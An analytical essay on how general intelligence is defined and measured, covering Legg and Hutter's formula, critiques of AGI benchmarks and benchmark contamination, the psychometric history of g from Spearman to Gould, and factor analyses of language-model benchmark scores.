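- e is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess.
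- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run, with rewards scaled so that they never total more than 1.
- V(π, e) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in e.
- K(e) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces e.
- 2^(−K(e)) is the weight on e, which halves with every extra digit. An environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-digit program has a weight of about one in a million.
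- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The formula gives more weight to simple environments, so an agent that expects patterns to continue can outscore one that doesn't. It also makes generality a matter of degree, since an agent can raise its score by doing better in more environments.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find K(e) for every environment. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a search program that goes through the environments in order, stops at the first whose shortest program is over a million digits long, and then runs that environment. The search program would then be a program for that environment and far shorter than a million digits, which is a contradiction. In practice, someone who finds a short program for an environment can't always rule out a shorter one. But Legg and Joel Veness showed in 2011 that researchers can still estimate scores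 by testing agents on short programs drawn at random.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger difficulty. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the reference machine is the idealised computer that fixes the language. Suppose the chess program is 5 digits shorter than the poker program on one reference machine and 5 digits longer on another. Chess then has 32 times the weight of poker on the first machine and 1/32 of it on the second. If these were the only two environments, a chess specialist would score higher than a poker specialist on the first machine and lower on the second.

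Switching reference machines can change K(e) by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That hardly matters for an environment whose program is a billion digits long, but short programs carry most of the weight, and a translator 100 digits long can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. They also proved that AIXI, the ideal agent Hutter had designed to maximise such scores, can get nearly the lowest if its designer and its examiner use different machines. The formula still describes precisely what a general agent would be, but the choice of reference machine determines the task distribution.

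### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that choice explicit. In this paper, posted in January, an agent A has AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution μ over them, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B that limits computing, memory, time, practice and the use of tools. The first axiom, breadth, is

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn from μ, θ is the pass mark and δ is the failure rate that the examiner will tolerate. With δ at 1 percent, this is the claim that the 300 tasks supported.

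The other four core axioms require the agent to learn a new task after limited practice, do better on new tasks because of earlier ones, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes such as a reworded question. Four more require it to pursue goals stated in general terms, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and keep to constraints. Majumdar requires all nine, so an agent that scored 100 percent without tools would not have AGI, because it couldn't gain anything from using them.

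Majumdar's main claim is that "A is AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody states the distribution of tasks. This follows if the agent does better on some tasks than on others, because changing the weights then changes its score, and a large enough change can turn a pass into a fail, as it did with the tax returns. Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" unless they specify a distribution. That is too strict, because people usually know roughly what "The shop is far away" means, even though it also depends on an unstated standard. Still, the dependence on a distribution is a good reason to ask forecasters which tasks they have in mind.

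Majumdar also concludes that no standard of AGI can hold across all distributions. The supporting theorem is that, on a finite list of tasks, the lowest weighted average an agent can get equals its score on its worst task. This is true, but an agent that scores 90 percent on its worst task would then average at least 90 percent under any weights. The conclusion therefore also requires assuming that every agent does badly at some task on the list.

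The proofs don't fully support some of the other conclusions either. According to the paper, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. The proof moves weight onto a task the agent fails, and it works only if the weight moved exceeds the tolerated failure rate. If an agent fails 1 percent of tasks and the examiner tolerates 5 percent, no change that moves less than 4 percent of the weight can make it fail the breadth axiom. Only an agent already at the tolerated failure rate is as fragile as Majumdar suggests. A theorem about robustness has a similar gap. The theorem is that an agent isn't robust if rewording hurts *any* share of its results, but the proof works only when the tolerance is zero.

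Another theorem is about transfer, the benefit that practice on some tasks brings to others. It limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its average on new ones to

√(2I/n),

where I measures how much information the trained agent carries about the tasks it practised on. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar takes this to mean that when I is small, good results in practice can't reliably show broad transfer. The formula points the other way, because a small I makes the gap small, so results in practice are a better guide to results on new tasks. It also sets no limit on how good those results can be.

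One claim is that no finite record of tests can settle, for every possible distribution, whether an agent has AGI. The algebra in the proof doesn't give the stated bound, but something close to it is true of borderline cases. No practical sample can separate a machine that fails 5 percent of tasks from one that fails 5.001 percent, though examiners rarely need to. To tell a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent, they can set 300 random tasks and accept the machine if it fails no more than seven. They will be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, whichever rate is the true one.

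Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Ever printing a 7 is one such property. Majumdar's undecidability result applies Rice's theorem to the property of satisfying the nine axioms. If the argument worked, no program could certify AGI in every case, and a machine trying to improve itself would have no sure way to check whether each successor had AGI.

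But Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, and these agents have a budget. An examiner can run an agent on each task until it finishes or uses up its budget, then mark the result. With a finite list of tasks, the examiner can always determine whether the agent passes, though it may take a long time. An unlimited list might make the question undecidable again, but the examiner could still get a good estimate of the agent's pass rate by sampling tasks. Even a sound proof of undecidability would show only that no single method works for every agent. Programmers still prove that particular programs halt, although Turing proved that no single method can decide this for every program.

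### Tests that confirm and tests that exclude

A test can be good at showing that a machine has an ability but nearly useless for showing that it doesn't, or the reverse. The percentages in the table are invented, and "able" means having whatever general ability the examiner is looking for.

| Test | Able machines that pass | Other machines that pass | A pass multiplies the odds of ability by | A fail divides them by |
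|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new olympiad problem | 20 percent | 0.1 percent | 200 | 1.25 |
| A simple game with unfamiliar rules | 99.9 percent | 50 percent | 2 | 500 |

A test meant to confirm an ability should use tasks that a machine without it would almost never pass, while a test meant to exclude the ability should use tasks that a machine with it would almost never fail. People often use a single test for both purposes and then argue about what the score means.

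The Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB), the set of twelve tests in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, is meant only to show that a machine lacks general intelligence. The machine receives a stream of inputs, each a row of ten ones and zeros, and has to predict the next row. In one test, it receives patterns that move one place to the right at every step, and then has to predict where a pattern it has never seen will go. Most of the tests run 5,000 times with random inputs, and a machine that makes one error fails.

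The testbed's designer, Matej Šprogar, built a learner from ordinary parts and adjusted it after each failure until it passed all twelve tests. But Šprogar says the learner isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense.

Some of the requirements may not be necessary. One forbids the machine to learn any repeating sequence in which the same digit is on twice in a row, because a nerve cell can't fire again immediately. A machine that could also learn those sequences would fail this requirement, even though it could do more. Another requires every input to leave a permanent trace, although *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that nothing with a fixed amount of memory can do this exactly. The requirements would be more convincing if people were known to meet them, but nobody can inspect and compare human brains in the way needed to find out.

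ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. If a general learner must be able to pick up a simple new game, this was strong evidence that the models weren't general learners.

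By November it no longer was. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Mowshowitz also reported 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so which model did better depends on which of Astra's scores we use. The setup is part of what Majumdar calls the budget, and a claim about the score is incomplete if it leaves out the setup.

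The November scores remove a good reason to say that models can't learn new games. But they are weaker evidence for generality than the March scores were against it, because the games cover a narrow range of tasks and developers had eight months to prepare for games of this kind.

### Training only on the past

Some researchers want a test that nobody could dismiss if an AI passed it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes testing whether an AI can rediscover known breakthroughs on its own.

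Success would strongly confirm general intelligence, but failure would do little to exclude it, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. Examiners could choose an easier discovery made soon after the cutoff, but the model might then need only to combine two published ideas, which is easier for something that has read the whole literature than for any one scientist. There may be a discovery between these extremes that takes real originality but not genius, though nobody has a good way to identify it.

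The attempts so far have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in Nature, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it and mostly imitated the language of its sources. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Einstein's discovery of general relativity depended heavily on coming up with that thought experiment, so even a correct answer would have been less impressive than it looked.

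Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The causes of such leaks include wrongly dated documents and errors in digitising them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for leaks using 2,344 dated historical events. The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to each event's description together with its year. They also asked it questions about the events, since correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. The models assigned lower probabilities to events from around their cutoff dates onwards, so the cutoffs seem to work on average. But a single misdated physics lecture could spoil the Einstein test without much changing an average over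 2,344 events.

Another method avoids training a new model by disguising the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known results as puzzles without the technical terms and ask ordinary models to solve them. However, a model trained on the solution may still recognise the problem.

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but are "structurally incapable" of arriving at the assumptions. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, so he had to invent a hypothesis that would explain it, a kind of reasoning philosophers call abduction. Unlike many claims in this debate, this one rules out a definite result, so one clean success would refute it. The failures so far support it only weakly, because a lack of data could explain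 them just as well. Far less text survives from before 1900 than engineers use to train a modern model.

An experiment with planets gives better evidence of the weakness that worries Zahavy. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned a different law for each system, all of them wrong, instead of the law of gravity. Such a model could do well on a random sample of familiar systems and still fail badly on an unfamiliar one, much as the office machine did with tax returns. Mullainathan doesn't think the limitation applies everywhere. When an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it had also drawn on ideas already in the literature.

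### When the test is wrong

All these calculations assume that a pass means the machine did the task and a fail means it didn't. Recent audits have found that benchmarks are often scored wrongly, with passes for tasks the machine didn't do and fails for tasks it did.

Tests can understate what a model can do. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere re-graded six widely used physics tests. Physicists reviewed 250 answers that the tests had marked wrong and found a real physics error in only 12. Leading models had scored as low as 30 percent, but scores rose as high as 94 percent after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. Anyone who had used the original scores to exclude an ability would have been badly misled. However, reviewing only the answers marked wrong can't reveal wrong answers that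 were marked right.

An audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, shows that a model can fail a test despite solving the problem, or pass by recalling the answer. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and reported in February 2026 that 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, at its release, compared with over 70 percent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of that drop is due to harder tasks, so memorisation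 can't explain all of it.

Leaked answers are hard to detect. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which some commercial models could fill in a wrong option that researchers had removed from a multiple-choice question, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the question before. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable in all circumstances. Leaks weaken the sampling argument. If a machine passes 300 tasks but had already seen the answers to 250, only 50 count, and the examiner can be 95 percent confident that it fails at most about 6 percent of the tasks in the distribution, rather than 1 percent.

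Selective reporting can raise scores without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves a rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will score about 19 points above its true level on average. Landgrebe and Smith see all of this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

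They conclude that the evidence from benchmarks is seriously compromised, which is fair for old public tests. The problem is much smaller for new tasks whose results anyone can check, such as finding a proof that Lean accepts. A perfect score can also be a bad sign. Suppose each answer in the key to a 300-question benchmark has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. A machine that always answered correctly would have only about a 1 in 430 chance of matching the whole key, so a machine that did match it would most likely have seen the key.

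## Whether test scores reveal a single general ability

A sample of tasks shows how often a person or a machine succeeds, but not whether those successes come from one ability or hundreds of separate ones. Psychologists have worked on that question since 1904, in the longest-running attempt to detect general intelligence. They give many people several tests and study how the scores correlate. AI researchers now do the same with models and have run into many of the same difficulties.

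### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared ratings of children's cleverness with tests of how well they could tell apart musical notes, shades of light and weights. In a village school with 24 pupils, all nine correlations between a rating and a sensory test were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

Spearman thought the true correlation was higher, because measurement errors lower the observed one. To correct for them, he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 is how well the ratings correlated with each other and 0.25 is how well the sensory tests did. The result is about 1. He checked the method by having a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to about 1, as it should have, since they were aiming at the same bands. He concluded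 that whatever the ratings had in common was identical to whatever the sensory tests had in common. Data from 24 children are weak support for that conclusion, because the correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation.

At a boys' preparatory school, Spearman found that the correlations among the boys' marks put their subjects in a constant order. Classics had the highest correlations with everything else, followed by French, English and mathematics. The correlations of these subjects with musical talent and the ability to tell notes apart followed almost exactly the same order. Spearman proposed that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and that each also needs something specific to it. The common part became known as g, though people usually forget that Spearman allowed for it to be a group of functions.

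### The tetrad test

Spearman's theory makes a prediction that scores can contradict, and in the 1920s he put it in a simple form. Suppose that g is the only thing four tests have in common, and that they correlate with it at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These figures are the tests' loadings. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Now divide the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations:

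- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. The difference between any two of them is called a tetrad difference, and Spearman's theory implies that it is always zero, apart from chance errors. If tests 3 and 4 both involved geometry, they would share something besides g. Their correlation might then be 0.60 instead of 0.42, which would raise the first product to 0.432 and leave the others unchanged.

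The preparatory school's marks came fairly close to giving equal products. Classics and French correlated at 0.83 and English and mathematics at 0.64, and multiplying the two gives 0.53. The other two ways of pairing the four subjects give 0.52 and 0.47. With at most 33 boys, chance could easily account for the differences.

### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) showed in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* that scores can pass Spearman's test even when no general ability produced them. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys to make up their marks on ten imaginary tests. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test only and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five. If two tests use 20 and 21 dice and share five, their expected correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

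At that time Spearman looked for a general factor by correlating the columns of a table of correlations, and took a result near 1 as proof. Thomson's arrangement had no general factor, yet the correlations for its four usable pairs of columns averaged 1.04. He estimated that it would take data from more than a thousand real boys even to begin to tell his arrangement from one with a general factor. He wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

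Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) recounts how Thomson left them to chance in later work. Suppose there are 10,000 small, independent abilities, so being strong in one doesn't make a person more likely to be strong in another. Test 1 draws on a random 81 percent of them and test 2 on a random 64 percent. On average, the tests share 0.81 × 0.64 × 10,000 = 5,184 abilities. If all the abilities count equally, the expected correlation is 5,184/√(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72, the same as before. If tests 3 and 4 draw on 49 and 36 percent, every other correlation matches too.

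| Tests | One general ability | Random draws from many small abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | √(0.81 × 0.49) = 0.63 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |

About 9 percent of the small abilities enter all four tests by chance. With twelve such tests, three at each of the four percentages, fewer than one in a thousand of the abilities would enter all twelve. So the tetrad differences can be zero even if no single ability matters much to all the tests.

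This pattern of correlations therefore can't distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's. The abstract of *Measuring mental capacity* calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they give radically different accounts of the brain. Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the method as an example of a general problem in science, that the same evidence can fit more than one theory. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi sketches a possible way to tell the models apart. If one factor fixed everybody's expected scores on four tests, those scores would all lie along a line, whereas thousands of abilities could put them anywhere. This may not rule out Spearman's model, though, because he held that each test also needs a specific ability, and stable differences in those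 abilities would also move people off the line.

Tredoux thinks that Thomson reintroduced g without acknowledging it. If any small ability can contribute to any test, Tredoux argues, each is already a piece of general ability, and the pool is "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". Tredoux has a point, because if general intelligence can be a set of abilities, somebody who is strong in most of Thomson's pool has plenty of it. Spearman himself allowed, in brackets, for a group of functions. So Thomson's model is an alternative to the idea of a single ability, but it is compatible with the idea of broad ability.

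### Why a first component always appears

The tetrad prediction failed because, in larger sets of tests, those with similar content correlate more than g alone allows. Two arithmetic tests, for example, have arithmetic in common as well as g. According to Heene, Spearman had accepted by 1932 that he needed extra "group factors", such as mechanical and arithmetical ability. Heene counts that as the refutation of g.

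Most supporters of g kept the name but changed what it referred to. They used it for the largest of several factors or for the first principal component, and Heene's main complaint against Mackintosh concerns the principal component. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The first one uses weights that make the sum vary most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Such weights always exist, so every set of scores has a first component, and finding one can't be a discovery about the mind.

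Its size isn't much of a discovery either. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variance. For ten tests that correlate at 0.3, that is 37 percent. Anyone who knew the average correlation knew this already.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi ran a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 48 percent of the variance (29 percent on average over a thousand reruns) and passed the standard check that one factor is enough. Real test batteries, such as the Wechsler scales, fail that check. Shalizi admits that this is a problem for Thomson's model, because a single factor fits its scores too well. The extra correlation between similar tests therefore counts against Thomson's purely random draws as well as against Spearman's original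 theory.

If all the correlations between test scores are positive, a general factor has to appear, but mathematics doesn't require them to be positive. Shalizi argues that they are positive because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, calls this kind of circularity "degenerate bootstrapping". The makers of early thermometers learned about temperature as they improved their instruments, but Akbay thinks intelligence testers, who mostly checked tests against other tests, learned little about intelligence.

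*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a partisan reply to Shalizi by a pseudonymous blogger, has a good counterexample. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery considered g a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine broad abilities. The correlations among its 29 tests were still all positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. When the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed the scores, g accounted for 59 percent of the variance the tests shared. Selecting tests may strengthen the correlations, but it is hard to believe that it creates them when the designers were hoping for something else.

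### Gould and reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused its defenders of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. He pointed out that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over ten years. These measurements would therefore correlate strongly and have a large first principal component, even though they have no common cause.

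Gould also argued that g disappears if researchers describe the same scores differently. A map-reader can give a position by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair of directions is more real. Similarly, the psychologist Louis Thurstone rotated the factors so that each described a group of similar tests and none was general. This argument is weaker than the turtle example, because when researchers let the rotated factors correlate, as test scores usually require, the factors correlate positively and a general factor reappears one level up.

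Tredoux replies that Thomson's small abilities are just as unobserved as g, and that it is odd to object to one hidden entity while allowing thousands. That is fair, but Perrin had several independent lines of evidence for atoms, whereas a factor is only arithmetic on scores. Thomson once suggested that factors might be no more real than an index of the cost of living. Such an index is useful, and nobody thinks it causes prices to rise. Gould's turtle shows that anyone who wants g to be a cause has to find evidence for it outside the correlations. (Pinker's comparison with horsepower avoids the difficulty, because it treats g only as a measure.)

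### Correlations without a common cause

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. A child who reasons well can work out what new words mean, and a larger vocabulary then makes it easier to reason. They called this mutualism, after the way species can benefit each other.

In their equations, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities raise that limit. With two abilities, growth stops when

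x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the limits each ability would have alone, and m is the strength of the help. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ vary equally from child to child and are completely independent. The finished abilities still correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). If m is 0.2, that is 0.38, the average that Spearman found in the village school, though there is no general ability anywhere in the model.

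Unlike Thomson's model, mutualism makes predictions about development. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested it in 2017 on 785 people aged 14 to 25, examined twice about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both results, although good schooling could also produce them. The main difficulty for the theory is that people who practise one mental skill usually get better at similar tasks and not much else. Its defenders can say that skills help each other only weakly and that the effect builds up over a whole childhood, but that makes the theory harder to test.

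Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. Every test draws on some processes specific to its subject, such as imagining shapes, and some general ones, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. The general processes are used in many more tests, so scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway add that a strong process can't make up for a weak one. If somebody's attention is good enough for a puzzle half the time and their spatial skill nine times in ten, they solve it about 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50 percent, because their attention would still limit them, as it would on other tests.

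Kovacs and Conway's theory explains why tests that strain memory and attention tend to have high loadings on g. They regard g as a summary of the scores, not their cause. But a few processes that limit performance on nearly everything come close to what many people mean by general intelligence. The remaining disagreement with Spearman is about whether these processes are one thing or several.

### The best evidence for a common cause

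Different test batteries usually give nearly the same g, though they should give different versions if g were just an average of whichever tests a psychologist picked. Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this in 2004 with 436 adults from a Minnesota study of twins reared apart and their families. The adults took three batteries with 42 tests in total, and all 861 correlations between tests were positive. The g factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or higher. In 2008, Johnson and colleagues did the same analysis with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The g factors correlated at 0.95 or higher, except in some comparisons involving a battery of four similar puzzles, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

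Johnson and colleagues correlated the g factors from different batteries in the same people. This avoids Heene's objection that defenders of g often compare only the loadings from two batteries, which can match even if the factors are unrelated. The studies rule out the idea that each battery creates its own g, but they don't refute Thomson's theory, although the blogger who answered Shalizi thinks they do. If every test draws at random on one large pool, two tests from different batteries overlap just as two from the same battery do, and their expected correlation follows the same formula. Factor analysis would then yield a single g across all the batteries.

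Most early research used people in rich Western countries with similar schools. In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore collected 97 sets of scores from 52,340 people in 31 non-Western countries. In 71 of the sets, factor analysis produced a single factor. In another 23, it produced several factors, and analyzing those factors produced a single one. The first factor accounted for 46 percent of the variance on average, about the same as in the West. So Western culture didn't create g, but we would also expect to find g everywhere if mutualism or process overlap theory were correct.

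Genetic studies look more promising because they examine influences on the scores. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) used DNA and seven cognitive tests from a British sample, with 11,263 to 331,679 people per test. They estimated how far the same genetic differences affected scores on different tests. One genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 percent of the genetic variation in test scores, but the share ranged from 9 percent for one test to 95 percent for another.

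That is good evidence that many of the genes involved have broad effects. It isn't evidence of a single ability, because genes that influence one small process will affect every test that uses that process. Shalizi makes a similar point about heritability. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, though nobody would call that sum a real trait.

Studies of brain damage come closest to separating the theories. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) mapped the injuries of 241 patients and compared them with scores on g. Low scores were associated with damage to a limited network, mostly in the left hemisphere, that connects frontal and parietal regions. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found in 80 patients that the loss of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) depended on the amount of damage to a set of regions active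 in many different tasks. The amount of damage to the brain's language regions didn't predict it.

If Thomson's small abilities were scattered evenly through the brain, the same amount of damage should do about the same harm anywhere. These studies count against that version of his model. They fit a general ability located in particular parts of the brain, but they fit process overlap at least as well, since the same regions support memory and attention. Shalizi adds that brain injuries also cause very specific losses, which nobody had predicted from factor analysis. For example, someone may lose the ability to recognise faces and keep nearly everything else. A handful of widely used processes seems more likely to me than either one general ability or thousands of equal ones, but no study so far has ruled out the single ability.

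### A general factor in AI models

Researchers can do the same analysis with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Zhu (2026) describes two such studies in *One Capability or Many?*. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. The following year David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. The correlations between tests averaged 0.73, higher than is usual among people.

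Later studies mostly agree that there is a general factor but disagree about how many others there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Aviya Maimon and colleagues, in another 2026 study that Zhu cites, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from which of several statistical rules each study uses to decide when to stop counting factors.

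Zhu set the rules before analyzing the data, which came from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The data covered 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work, such as professional writing and customer service. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the preset rule kept only one factor. Zhu then hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81 percent, which was a small but statistically clear improvement, but the result reversed with another family of prediction methods. A single number therefore captures most of the information in the scores, but apparently not all of it.

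The best-known attempt to put every model on one scale is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Few models have taken the same benchmarks, so they estimate a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, from

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and passes through 50 percent when C equals D. On their original scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 3. GPT-4 should then score 50 percent on it and GPT-5 about 96 percent. The published index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

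Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Other data give similar results. *Messier* (2026) fitted one scale to a separate collection of results from AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a single scale fitted to 40 measures reproduced their scores with a median correlation of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.70.

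A single scale fits the scores well, though Ho and colleagues write that one number can't capture everything a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software-repair test and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The scale is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks only because it doesn't tie the score to anything outside them, such as how long a task takes a person.

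### Size, date and training data

Gould's turtle example is a more serious worry for tests of AI models than for tests of people. AI models vary widely in size and age, and newer or larger models tend to be better at everything. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with a model's size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A factor analysis of many such benchmarks would find a strong general factor that was just the models' size.

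Spearman met the same problem with children's ages. In one of his groups, intelligence and fine hearing seemed to be negatively related, at −0.39. After he allowed for age, the correlation became +0.41.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that studies of AI models have often made this mistake because they borrowed a method from psychology that does not account for model size. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from another large set of scores, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Dates alone explained about half the variance in the leading factor. Removing their effect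 cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with only 96 configurations, the true drop could be between zero and about 33 percentage points.

Much of the correlation survives these corrections. They may also remove too much, since making a model larger may be what gives it a broader ability. If so, correcting for size removes part of the ability researchers are looking for. Zhu makes much the same point about correcting for dates, since later models include real progress.

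Training data are harder to correct for. Most companies train on much the same text from the internet, and a company that improves its data usually adds mathematics, code and science together. Companies also test new models on the popular benchmarks before release and fix the weak spots. These practices would make scores rise together even if the skills had nothing in common inside the model. Many of the models are also versions of one another, so they are not a fair sample, just as 600 people from a few dozen families would not be.

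### Achievement or intelligence

Psychologists distinguish achievement, which is what someone has learned, from intelligence, which is how well they learn or handle something new. Ilić and Gignac asked in the title of their paper which of the two their factor showed, and left the question open. In another paper that year, Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that current AI systems show achievement or expertise, because they pass the kinds of tasks that engineers trained them on.

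Among people, it matters less whether a test measures knowledge or the ability to learn. In a 2007 study of more than 70,000 English children, Ian Deary and colleagues found that g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall exam results at 16. When pupils have had similar lessons, the ones who know the most are mostly the ones who learn best. The same doesn't hold for models, because one may have trained on a thousand times as much text as another. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is a better objection to treating scores as a measure of achievement, since nobody could have taught it that. But such successes come from a few leading models in a few fields, and factor analysis needs scores from many models on many tests.

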